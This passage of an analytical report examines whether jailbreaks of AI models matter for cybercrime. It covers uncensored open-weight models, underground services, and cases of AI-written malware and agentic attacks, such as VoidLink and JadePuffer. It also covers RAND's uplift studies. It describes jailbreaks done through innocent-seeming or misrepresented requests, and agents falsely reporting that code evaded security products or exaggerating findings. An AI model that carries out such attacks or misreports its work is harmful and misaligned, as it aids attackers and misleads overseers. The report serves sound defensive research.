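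| No AI | From nothing for leaked code to thousands of dollars | Working malware, though security products may recognise it | Good, if the seller is honest | Depends on the seller |

A jailbreak lets an attacker misuse the strongest models, but these run on the provider's computers, where the provider can monitor their use. Some attackers lower the cost and the risk by using other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a company's models. Thieves collect the keys from poorly secured AI tools, and the owners pay for the buyers' use. If the provider bans the account, the attacker loses only a key and can buy another.

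Attackers don't need a jailbreak for requests that look innocent. In September 2025 Google found malware, now named HONESTCUE, that sends Gemini a request for a piece of code while the malware is running. Google thought the request was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from. The developer seemed to have modest technical skills and was probably still testing the idea. But an attacker has to understand a malicious program fairly well to know what ordinary code it needs, so this method suits programmers better than complete beginners.

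Many attackers could also do without AI. Anyone satisfied with standard ransomware can join an affiliate programme or use leaked source code, so a chatbot's refusal is a small obstacle to someone who knows where to find either. A refusal is more of an obstacle to people who want custom malware or have no contacts in the criminal market.

Most attackers with a choice of models seem to prefer the mainstream ones. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which took a lot of expertise and computing power to run. The chat histories that Cisco Talos recovered also came mostly from closed models. If uncensored models were as good and as convenient, attackers would have little reason to put up with refusals and monitoring.

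### The supply of uncensored models

Uncensored models are at least easy to find. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to count those on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-weight models. The site hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024, too many to install and test one by one, so the researchers relied on the descriptions that developers post with their models. These often name the earlier model a new one was built from and the data used to train it. A model built from an uncensored model, or trained on data made for such models, is probably uncensored too.

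They mapped these relationships in a graph of 17,104 models. A machine-learning system used 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored and 171 labelled datasets to label the rest of the graph. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or some 400 models, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also did not measure how many uncensored models the system had missed.

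Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, so the total includes models that never had any as well as models that someone altered to stop them refusing requests. The most popular, a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral, had more than 19 million downloads, and there is no reason to think that most of the people who downloaded it were criminals.

The researchers also looked for services that used these models. Of 188 AI applications listed in seven online directories, they found 52 that ran on uncensored models. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Some of the applications and listings offered malicious code or help with hacking, but others offered erotic role-play, so the study is better evidence that these services are available than that attackers want them.

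Even so, the supply of uncensored models would be hard to cut off. Hugging Face removed them only after users reported them, and a third of those in the study had already spread to five other platforms. Experienced forum members gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own replacements for paid criminal chatbots. That help lowers the barrier Walton described, although newcomers still have to follow the instructions and find a powerful enough computer. An attacker also needs only one good model, so the quality of the best uncensored models matters more than their number.

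### Underground AI services from WormGPT to Luciferus

People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay for an underground AI service. Two early examples, WormGPT and FraudGPT, appeared in 2023. Building a new language model takes a lot of expertise, data and computing power, and most sellers seem to have avoided it. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite examined 212 malicious AI applications and identified eight underlying models.

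In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, a later service, ran on jailbroken commercial models, including Gemini, which its operators had connected to several open-source tools. Its sellers had advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could generate malware, ransomware and phishing content by itself. Despite the advertised privacy, at least some of the customers' requests went to a mainstream provider. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

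A service like this lets every customer use one seller's jailbreak, but it also makes them all depend on the seller's accounts. By closing those accounts, Google could cut off customers it might never have identified individually.

Luciferus, which appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026, may have avoided that weakness. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes research by the security company Sophos into the service, which its seller marketed as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller advertised a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude cannot shut it down.

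The forum advertisement for Luciferus listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while its own website listed prices from $22 to about $47. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan and received source code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test did not show whether the malware worked. Sophos concluded that such services let less skilled people do what only experienced developers could do before, but one untested answer is weak evidence for that.

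Sophos's comparison with jailbreaks is more persuasive. Jailbreaks stop working when the provider patches them, whereas the seller of an uncensored model controls when it changes. Underground markets still sell both kinds of service, and buyers often can't tell which one they are getting.

### How far open-weight models trail

The usefulness of an uncensored model depends largely on the open-weight model it came from. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from its competitor DeepSeek. It gave them 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and had them attempt longer attacks on simulated networks. They performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight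 Models on Cyber?*. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap again in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines many cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

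A single average can hide large differences between tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It did less well on complete attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was still Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

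Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did much worse on difficult exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

These tests mostly measure how well models find vulnerabilities and break into systems. A basic password stealer is much easier to write, so the best open-weight models may already be good enough for ordinary malware, even if they remain months behind on the hardest attacks.

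Price is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and an attacker who already had suitable hardware would pay only to run it.

Attackers don't necessarily need an altered copy either. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. Their test of simple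 techniques also can't show how well Claude would withstand more elaborate ones.

### What a six-month lead is worth

How much jailbreaks help attackers depends on how good the substitutes are. If the substitutes are as good as mainstream models, stopping jailbreaks changes little, because attackers can switch. If mainstream models are better, jailbreaks give attackers an advantage, but only until the substitutes catch up. The substitutes are probably as good for writing ordinary malware but worse for the most difficult exploits.

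Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of how long a safeguard stays useful. Suppose a closed model becomes the first to perform a type of attack in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in July. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would keep that ability from attackers for six months. A jailbreak found in February would give attackers five months of extra access, while one found in June would give them one month. After July, fixing a jailbreak would mainly affect people who cannot use the open-weight model.

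By then the company will probably have released a better closed model, and its safeguards would protect a new set of abilities. As long as the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at about six months, safeguards can keep each new ability from attackers for about that long. The protection would disappear if open-weight models caught up completely, and it would last longer if closed models pulled further ahead.

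The six-month gap, which AISI describes as preparation time, is useful if defenders act during it. Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself, to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

But finding a vulnerability protects no one until users receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A delay also does less against ordinary malware, because no single fix can protect a computer from all of it.

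Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for jailbreaks. One part of the score measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with the tools they already have. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops and the jailbreak receives the lowest rating. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have been serious, but the same discovery today would score zero because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. The other parts of the score cover how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could learn of it.

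In June 2026 the American government considered a jailbreak serious enough to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic took them offline within hours but disputed how serious the jailbreak was, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. About two weeks later, the government let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and GLM-5.2 had come out in the meantime.

SecureWorld reported that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs and argued that its release undercut the restrictions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, similarly argued that restricting closed models could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers. Their argument is reasonable for finding bugs but probably overstated for cybersecurity as a whole. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so the restrictions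 could still have kept some abilities from attackers for a while.

### Safeguards beyond refusals

Providers use filters as well as the model's own refusals to stop attackers. The filters on requests to Fable 5 are meant to block any help with creating, improving or debugging malware, while still letting defenders take existing malware apart and study it.

The boundary is hard to draw, so Anthropic sets the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attackers but also interrupts more legitimate work. Defenders face these interruptions even when attackers have already moved to another model.

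Verified access is meant to let vetted security professionals do work that the filters would otherwise block. Z.ai also restricted access at first, giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios. Once a developer releases a model's weights, however, it can no longer decide who uses the model.

Monitoring and account bans work more slowly, but they can catch people whose individual requests looked harmless, because an investigator can see the requests' combined purpose. A ban usually comes after an attacker has already received some help. It still hinders the attacker, and what the provider learns can improve its other safeguards. Google used its investigations of state-backed groups to strengthen both its filters and Gemini itself.

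### Whether friction is enough

Refusals can prevent attacks even if there is always a way around them. Someone whose request is refused has to spend time on a jailbreak, learn to run another model or trust a criminal seller, and some people will give up. Those with the least skill have the most trouble with all three. The seller of Luciferus evidently expected customers to pay every month to avoid jailbreaking, although Markovic does not report how many did.

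Investigators seldom notice people who ask an AI model for malware, get refused and give up. It is therefore hard to tell how many people refusals stop, and evidence from known attackers tends to make refusals look less effective than they are.

Determined attackers do get past a model's refusals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had jailbroken Claude, in part with requests that looked innocent. They chose the targets and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out much of the work. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Open-weight models were already available, so the operators presumably thought Claude was worth the extra effort and the risk of discovery. The jailbreak may therefore have mattered a good deal to the campaign.

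Most would-be attackers are not running espionage campaigns, and those who give up easily when a model refuses were probably the least likely to succeed. Refusals may therefore reduce the number of attempted attacks more than the harm attacks cause. Underground services weaken even that effect, because their customers don't have to deal with refusals themselves.

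## How well AI-written malware works

AI-written malware has worked in real attacks, so the third premise is true at least some of the time. But the best examples involve people who already had relevant skills, and there is little evidence about how long such malware keeps working once defenders know about it.

### Three levels of working malware

People who say that malware works may mean any of three things:

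| Level | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The program starts and carries out its instructions without crashing | A test on any suitable computer |
| It does its job | It steals, locks or controls what the attacker wanted on a real victim's computer | Traces from a victim |
| It keeps working | It still does its job after defenders respond | Attacks over weeks or months |

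Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. A password stealer that runs on its author's computer may fail on a victim's because the victim uses a different browser or has a security product that blocks it. If it does work there, it may stop working once security companies get a copy and update their products.

### Code from uncensored and jailbroken models

The uncensored models that criminals discuss most produce the least impressive results. *Dark AI* (2026), a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reports tests of the most popular ones. None produced a tool that an attacker could use straight away. The best scripts had a sound overall design, but essential parts were broken or only partly worked, and the worst scripts did not run.

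BI.ZONE also analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums and similar sites. Over 77% of them were about ways around the restrictions on public models. According to BI.ZONE, code from jailbroken models usually contained errors and failed to run, although skilled attackers could combine the usable fragments into working code. BI.ZONE does not report how many programs this finding is based on or which models wrote them.

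BI.ZONE did not name the uncensored models it tested either, and the most popular ones are not necessarily the best. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), by the security company Check Point's research group, shows forum users installing uncensored models that were already more than two years old. BI.ZONE published its results in June 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. Coding agents can also correct their own errors, so a first draft that crashes is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

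Mainstream models do better. The Check Point digest cites tests by the developers of a legitimate security research tool. For about $0.03 per vulnerability, leading commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program. The developers labelled models running on a user's own computer "often broken". Code that compiles may still crash or do nothing useful, so even the commercial models' result falls short of the first level.

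### AI-generated samples in circulation

Arctic Wolf Labs, another security company's research team, looked for AI-written malware already in circulation. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it found 22,331 files in malware collections that matched its rules for spotting AI-generated code or software that contacts a model. Analysts then read 92 scripts closely. These are not a representative sample, because the analysts chose them for their variety, unusual behaviour and clues to who wrote them.

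Some of the scripts could never have worked, often because they tried to load a well-known Windows hacking program as though it were an add-on for the Python programming language. No such add-on exists, so these scripts stopped before they did anything malicious.

Other programs did only part of what their authors intended. One could spread between poorly protected servers and use them to mine cryptocurrency, but bugs kept it from hiding anything, even though its author had named it a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence).

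NyxStealer, a commercial password stealer, was among the most mature programs. Its code showed signs of AI help, but the program had gone through six generations, and Arctic Wolf thought its design choices came from people who understood how malware behaves in practice. Arctic Wolf describes the broken programs as a small subset, but it did not run all 22,331 files, so the share that worked is unknown.

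Signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files at the time of collection. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that much of the malware was new or designed to avoid detection. Some files may instead have gone undetected because they were harmless or too broken to do anything. Even a working program that antivirus products miss at first may stop working once defenders have had a chance to respond.

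Arctic Wolf tested only a subset of the samples in its laboratory, and its own product blocked most of those before they could run. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but it is plausible, because a product that analyzes how a program is built and what it does can catch malware that has no known signature.

### VoidLink

VoidLink is much stronger evidence that AI can write sophisticated malware. It is a set of tools for secretly controlling Linux servers, especially those in cloud data centres. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) attributes almost all of the code to an AI coding agent, probably directed by a single developer. The project seems to have begun in late November 2025. By 4 December VoidLink was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code, although the AI-generated plan had set out 30 weeks of work for three teams.

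The developer still did some of the skilled work, directing the agent and reviewing what it produced. Check Point found that the developer had also given the agent a design outline and a small amount of existing code, and in its later digest credited the developer with "deep security knowledge".

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* gives a lower estimate of the skill required. Elastic, also a security company, obtained the source code of the part that hides VoidLink from a server's administrators. It concluded that someone with "moderate Linux knowledge" could produce such software by repeatedly revising drafts with an AI assistant. The files included ten successive versions of one component and programs built for particular versions of Linux, which suggested that a person had tested the code on real systems and given the errors back to the assistant.

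Neither company knows who the developer was, so both inferred the developer's skill from the files. The difference between their estimates matters because far more people have a moderate knowledge of Linux than could write this kind of software unaided. But even Elastic's estimate describes someone more skilled than a novice.

Check Point's timeline may also overstate how fast the AI worked. Cisco Talos found VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, two months before Check Point says the project began. Talos thinks the attackers were using version 1.0 and that Check Point's documents describe version 2.0. If so, the agent spent that week rebuilding an existing tool rather than turning a new idea into working malware.

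The best evidence that VoidLink worked comes from its victims. In January 2026 Check Point had not yet seen it in active attacks, according to VPNCentral's *Why VoidLink stands out from earlier AI malware claims*. Talos later linked it to a group that had probably been active since at least 2019 and had broken into technology and financial companies. The group got in with passwords it already had or by exploiting software vulnerabilities, then installed VoidLink to hide its presence. The group did not seem to use AI during the break-ins.

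Talos could not rule out that VoidLink was being used in authorised security exercises. The malware logs every action and gives its users different levels of access, which a company would need for lawful testing but criminals rarely bother with. Talos published signatures for detecting VoidLink but did not report how well the malware worked afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the developer needed a jailbreak. Check Point could not tell whether the developer started the project the way they did to get round the model's safeguards or just to work efficiently.

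### JadePuffer

In the JadePuffer extortion case, an AI agent wrote code during the attack. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes the case as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the cloud security company that recorded the attack.

The agent got in through a known flaw in a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. It then attacked a separate database server. In all, it ran more than 600 pieces of code. When it failed to log in to an account it had created, it sent a working correction 31 seconds later. The code that Sysdig captured then encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals.

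The code ran and did serious damage, but the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying, because the agent never saved the encryption key. According to a comment in the code, the agent had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The suspect Bitcoin address appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a real wallet with 737 transactions, so Clark could not tell whether the model or the operator had supplied it.

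A person did more of the work than "end to end" suggests. Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that someone had chosen the victim and set up the servers used in the attack. The agent also used a database password it had not found in the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained it earlier.

Clark nevertheless argues that an attacker now needs little more than the money to run an agent. Aaron Walton of Expel is less impressed. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he compares the operator to an amateur for failing to make sure that anyone kept the decryption key. Both views fit the evidence, since an unskilled person may have been able to destroy a company's data with an agent without knowing enough to notice that the extortion scheme could not work.

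The attack also met little resistance. Clark acknowledges that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated and that the targets were neglected systems exposed to the internet. The agent responded to text that someone had "planted" for it to find, so the Langflow server may have been a decoy for recording attacks. If it was, success there would be weak evidence of how the agent would do against a well-defended network.

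Later in July the same operator returned to the Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that it was designed to encrypt about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, and that no antivirus product recognised it at the time. Its designer had corrected the worst mistake of the first attack by letting the operator keep a key for recovering the files. When an attempt to download the program failed, the agent spent less than five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts to install it another way.

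Clark does not report that the program encrypted any files on the server, or show that AI wrote it. The second attack is therefore better evidence that an agent can solve problems than that AI-written ransomware works.

### Staying ahead of security products

To keep malware working, an attacker has to test it against the products that might stop it. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker who set up a laboratory with security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and used AI agents to help write and test malware there. Some of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Sophos thinks the attacker probably got round Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

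The attacker developed nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. Most failed at first. After several rounds of changes, the agents reported that almost all of them got past the security products, but the laboratory's records did not clearly support this, and Sophos could not explain the discrepancy. Sophos has a commercial interest in doubting that its product failed, but false reports of success would also be a problem for an attacker, who might use a program that a victim's computer blocks at once.

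People reviewed the results and decided what to try next. Sophos also linked the work to known ransomware and data theft operations, which shows that experienced criminals use AI to try to stay ahead of defenders. It doesn't establish how often they succeed.

### Malware that calls a model while running

Malware can also use a language model while it runs. HONESTCUE gets some of its code from Gemini this way, whereas VoidLink does not need a model once its code is finished. A person could write the rest of a program like HONESTCUE by hand, so its use of a model is not evidence that a model wrote it.

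HONESTCUE is designed to be harder to detect. The code it gets from Gemini isn't in the original file, where a security product might find it, and runs in memory without being saved to disk. Google Threat Intelligence Group found many slightly different samples, all submitted by one user to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products. This suggested to Google that one person or a small group was testing whether the malware would be caught.

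The approach also creates weaknesses, because the program stops working if it cannot reach the model, if the provider closes the account behind it, or if the model returns faulty code. About 8% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection showed signs of contacting a model while running. Most of the uses Arctic Wolf Labs observed were simple, such as choosing names or generating messages. By early 2026, Google had seen no experiment of this kind that fundamentally changed the threat.

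### Attacks that need little new malware

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude Code mostly ran existing tools. The jailbreak mainly gave the operators an agent that could do the work of an intrusion, rather than new malware. Anthropic put the automated share of the campaign at 80 to 90%, according to Learning Library's *AI‑Driven Hacks*, a transcript of a discussion among security specialists.

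That percentage measures the agent's share of the work, not its quality. By Anthropic's account, the operators tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in only a few. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so people had to check its work. Critics argued that the low success rate made the automation less impressive than it sounded. Their point is fair, but a few successful break-ins can be enough for a spy agency, and nobody knows how many of the same targets a human team would have broken into.

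Claude's main contribution to this attack was to run tools, interpret the results and choose the next step. A test that asked it for a password stealer would miss this, so the ability to write malware is the wrong thing to measure for attacks like this one. Axios reports a similar case from the security company Sygnia, in which a lone hacker used AI to carry out well-known attacks on cloud systems in 72 hours instead of weeks. In its first attack, JadePuffer's agent encrypted the records with a function built into the database software, so it didn't need separate ransomware.

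The quality of malware still matters when attackers want to stay hidden for months or lock thousands of computers. VoidLink's developer and the attacker in the Sophos case evidently thought new code was worth the effort. But the third premise is narrower than it needs to be, because a jailbreak could lead to more attacks even if the model wrote no malware, provided it did enough of the other work.

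### Recognising AI-written code

Judgements about AI-written malware are only as good as analysts' ability to recognise it. They usually look for habits that are common in models' code:

- comments that explain obvious steps
- numbered tasks and decorative headings
- emojis
- a model's name in a file name, or references left over from a web search

In VoidLink, for example, Elastic Security Labs found a comment explaining three lines of code that any experienced programmer would have understood without it. Analysts can also consider behaviour, as Clark does in arguing that a person could not have diagnosed and fixed the failed login in 31 seconds.

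None of these signs is conclusive. Human programmers also use emojis and write unnecessary comments, and they may copy the style of AI-written code they have seen. Two of Arctic Wolf's rules, which looked mainly for emojis in code, accounted for 30% and 9% of its matches. Attackers can also remove the signs, and analysts may then mistake AI-written malware for human work.

Analysts made that mistake with VoidLink. In its first report, Check Point Research attributed the malware to developers with "a high level of technical expertise" across several programming languages. It learned about the AI agent only because the developer had left planning documents and other files exposed online. Such records are much better evidence of AI use than the style of the code, but attackers seldom leave them where researchers can find them.

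After that experience, Check Point Research recommended assuming by default that AI may have helped write any new malware. That assumption is sensible for an investigator who might otherwise overestimate the size of a criminal group, but it can't be used to count AI-written malware because it would put every new program in the same category. Even when analysts are right that a model wrote the code, they usually can't tell whether the attacker used a jailbreak, an uncensored model or a request that the model had no reason to refuse.

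Security companies also have reasons to publish their most striking cases, since an apparent first attracts attention and they sell protection against the threats they describe. Check Point called VoidLink the start of a new era, and Sysdig called JadePuffer the first of its kind. A script that crashed on its author's computer would rarely reach either company, so published cases probably make AI-written malware look more successful than it usually is.

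A company's own casework is a less selective source. In the year to June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 customer cases for AI involvement and, after reviewing each one, confirmed 34 as malicious activity involving AI. Those 34 may include cases where attackers used a fake AI product as bait but had no help from a model.

Published cases can make attackers look less competent than they are. Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks contained basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left in the malware. Researchers often discover that AI was involved from mistakes like these. An attacker who avoided them could use AI-written malware successfully for months without appearing in any study of it.

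## Whether AI makes novices into capable attackers

In 2025 chatbots did little to turn novices into capable attackers, but by the spring of 2026 coding agents could do much of the attacking for them. This makes the fourth premise, that AI enables people to attack who could not do so before, much more plausible, although most of the evidence comes from undefended practice targets.

### How researchers measure uplift

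To measure uplift, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI. They can't watch one person attempt a task for the first time twice, so they compare two groups:

uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without it

Researchers need to test novices without a chatbot as well as novices with one. Otherwise, they might credit AI with break-ins that would have happened anyway. For example, if 30% of novices with a chatbot break into a practice system and 28% of those without one also succeed, the chatbot has added only two percentage points.

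The groups also have to be alike. If people could choose whether to use AI, the most motivated or skilled people might choose it more often, and they would probably have done better even without it. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups get bigger.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate, who was also one of its two authors, through almost a year of hacking exercises with an AI agent. It suggests that the agent made it easier to start by giving the student an overview and some structure. The study compared the student's results with those of 29 people who had tried the same national competition, most of whom had more hacking experience. But the student already had about six years of vocational experience with computer systems, and nobody knows how the same person would have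 done without the agent.

### RAND's randomised trial

The best controlled evidence comes from a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half had no AI. The researchers also separated novices from participants with more technical skill.

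The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were statistically insignificant.

"Insignificant" here means that a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, not that AI made no difference. In an invented example, 19 of 40 novices with AI finish, compared with 12 of 40 without it, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 points in favour of the group without AI to 38.5 points in favour of the group with it, so the result is compatible with no uplift but also with a very large one. With four times as many people and the same percentages, the interval would run from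 about 7 to 28 points in favour of the group with AI, and the result would be significant.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because subtracting one group's uplift from the other's combines the uncertainty in both estimates. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the larger gain for novices as limited evidence that AI narrows gaps in skill.

The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because if none of 78 people with AI could finish a task, the true success rate among similar people would probably be below 4%. The study could still have missed small differences between the groups, but any help from the chatbots was seldom enough for people to complete a difficult attack.

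AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Schachner and Wachter's student had a similar experience. Onboarding could increase the number of attacks even when it rarely leads to success, because someone who would have given up at the first error message may now make an attempt.

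AI may also have made people faster. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also not statistically significant. The figures cover only people who finished, so random assignment does less to make the groups comparable. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish, and their slow times would then make AI look less useful than it was.

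Half of the participants with AI, or about 39 people, had a model refuse at least one request. Of these, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. Refusals probably don't explain why so few people finished the harder chains, since the other half met no refusals and nearly all of them failed as well. However, some people in that half may never have got far enough to ask for anything a model would refuse.

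The trial compared people using ordinary AI models with people using no AI, so it measured the total effect of AI with its refusals in place. To measure what jailbreaks add, RAND would have needed a third group using the same models with the refusals switched off.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a larger comparison, from a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Here, by contrast, experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. One plausible reason is that experts notice sooner when an agent has gone wrong. But the organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the others in ability or effort. Neither study settles whether novices or experts gain more.

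### The same challenges with a coding agent

In RAND's June 2026 follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's earlier challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity and intervened only a little, to get around stalled programs.

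| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Leading models of 2025, used as chatbots | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, used through a coding agent |
| Who carried out the attack | The participants | The agent |
| Comparison group | Participants without AI | None |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |

Three things changed between the studies: the models were newer, they could take actions as well as answer questions, and they did the work that participants had previously done. RAND changed all three at once, so its results can't show how much each change mattered, but other tests give some idea.

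The models had improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out six months later. On that trend, the tasks a model could complete would have become about 2.4 times longer between the two dates.

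Even moderate improvements in an agent's reliability at each step can make a large difference to a long attack. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time will complete all ten in 11% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so in 60%. This example is hypothetical and assumes that one failure ends the attempt. A good agent can often go back and try something else, which raises its chances further.

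The software that lets models act may have mattered as much as the newer models. The American consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only one completed the whole attack. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working on a task, then closed the gap between the models. Testing models without a good harness can therefore make most of them look much less dangerous than they are.

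A harness helps because it lets the model run commands and read the results without relying on the novice. Someone using a chatbot has to run the suggested command, understand what happened and explain any error to the model, which novices do badly. In DFRLab's small experiment in 2023, one participant spent over an hour following a wrong answer. An agent reads the error and tries again, as JadePuffer's did after its failed login.

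Once the agent does nearly everything, a novice's chance of success depends mostly on two things:

chance of success ≈ chance of getting the agent running × chance that the agent succeeds

If 60% of novices could install an agent and give it a usable goal, and the agent then succeeded 90% of the time, about 54% of novices would succeed, even if almost none could have done so alone. In this invented example, the skill barrier, meaning the knowledge a person needs to carry out an attack, has moved from understanding attacks to installing software. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people still find Claude Code daunting to install, but expect that obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help with installation.

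The follow-up did not test this with novices. RAND's researchers ran the agent and knew the challenges had solutions. They could also recognise a stalled program, which a beginner might mistake for slow progress. One model built on what another had already done to the same target, so the reported time and cost may be too low for at least one run. Still, the researchers added so little expertise that many novices could probably complete the same challenges with the same agent. RAND could check this by repeating its trial with coding agents.

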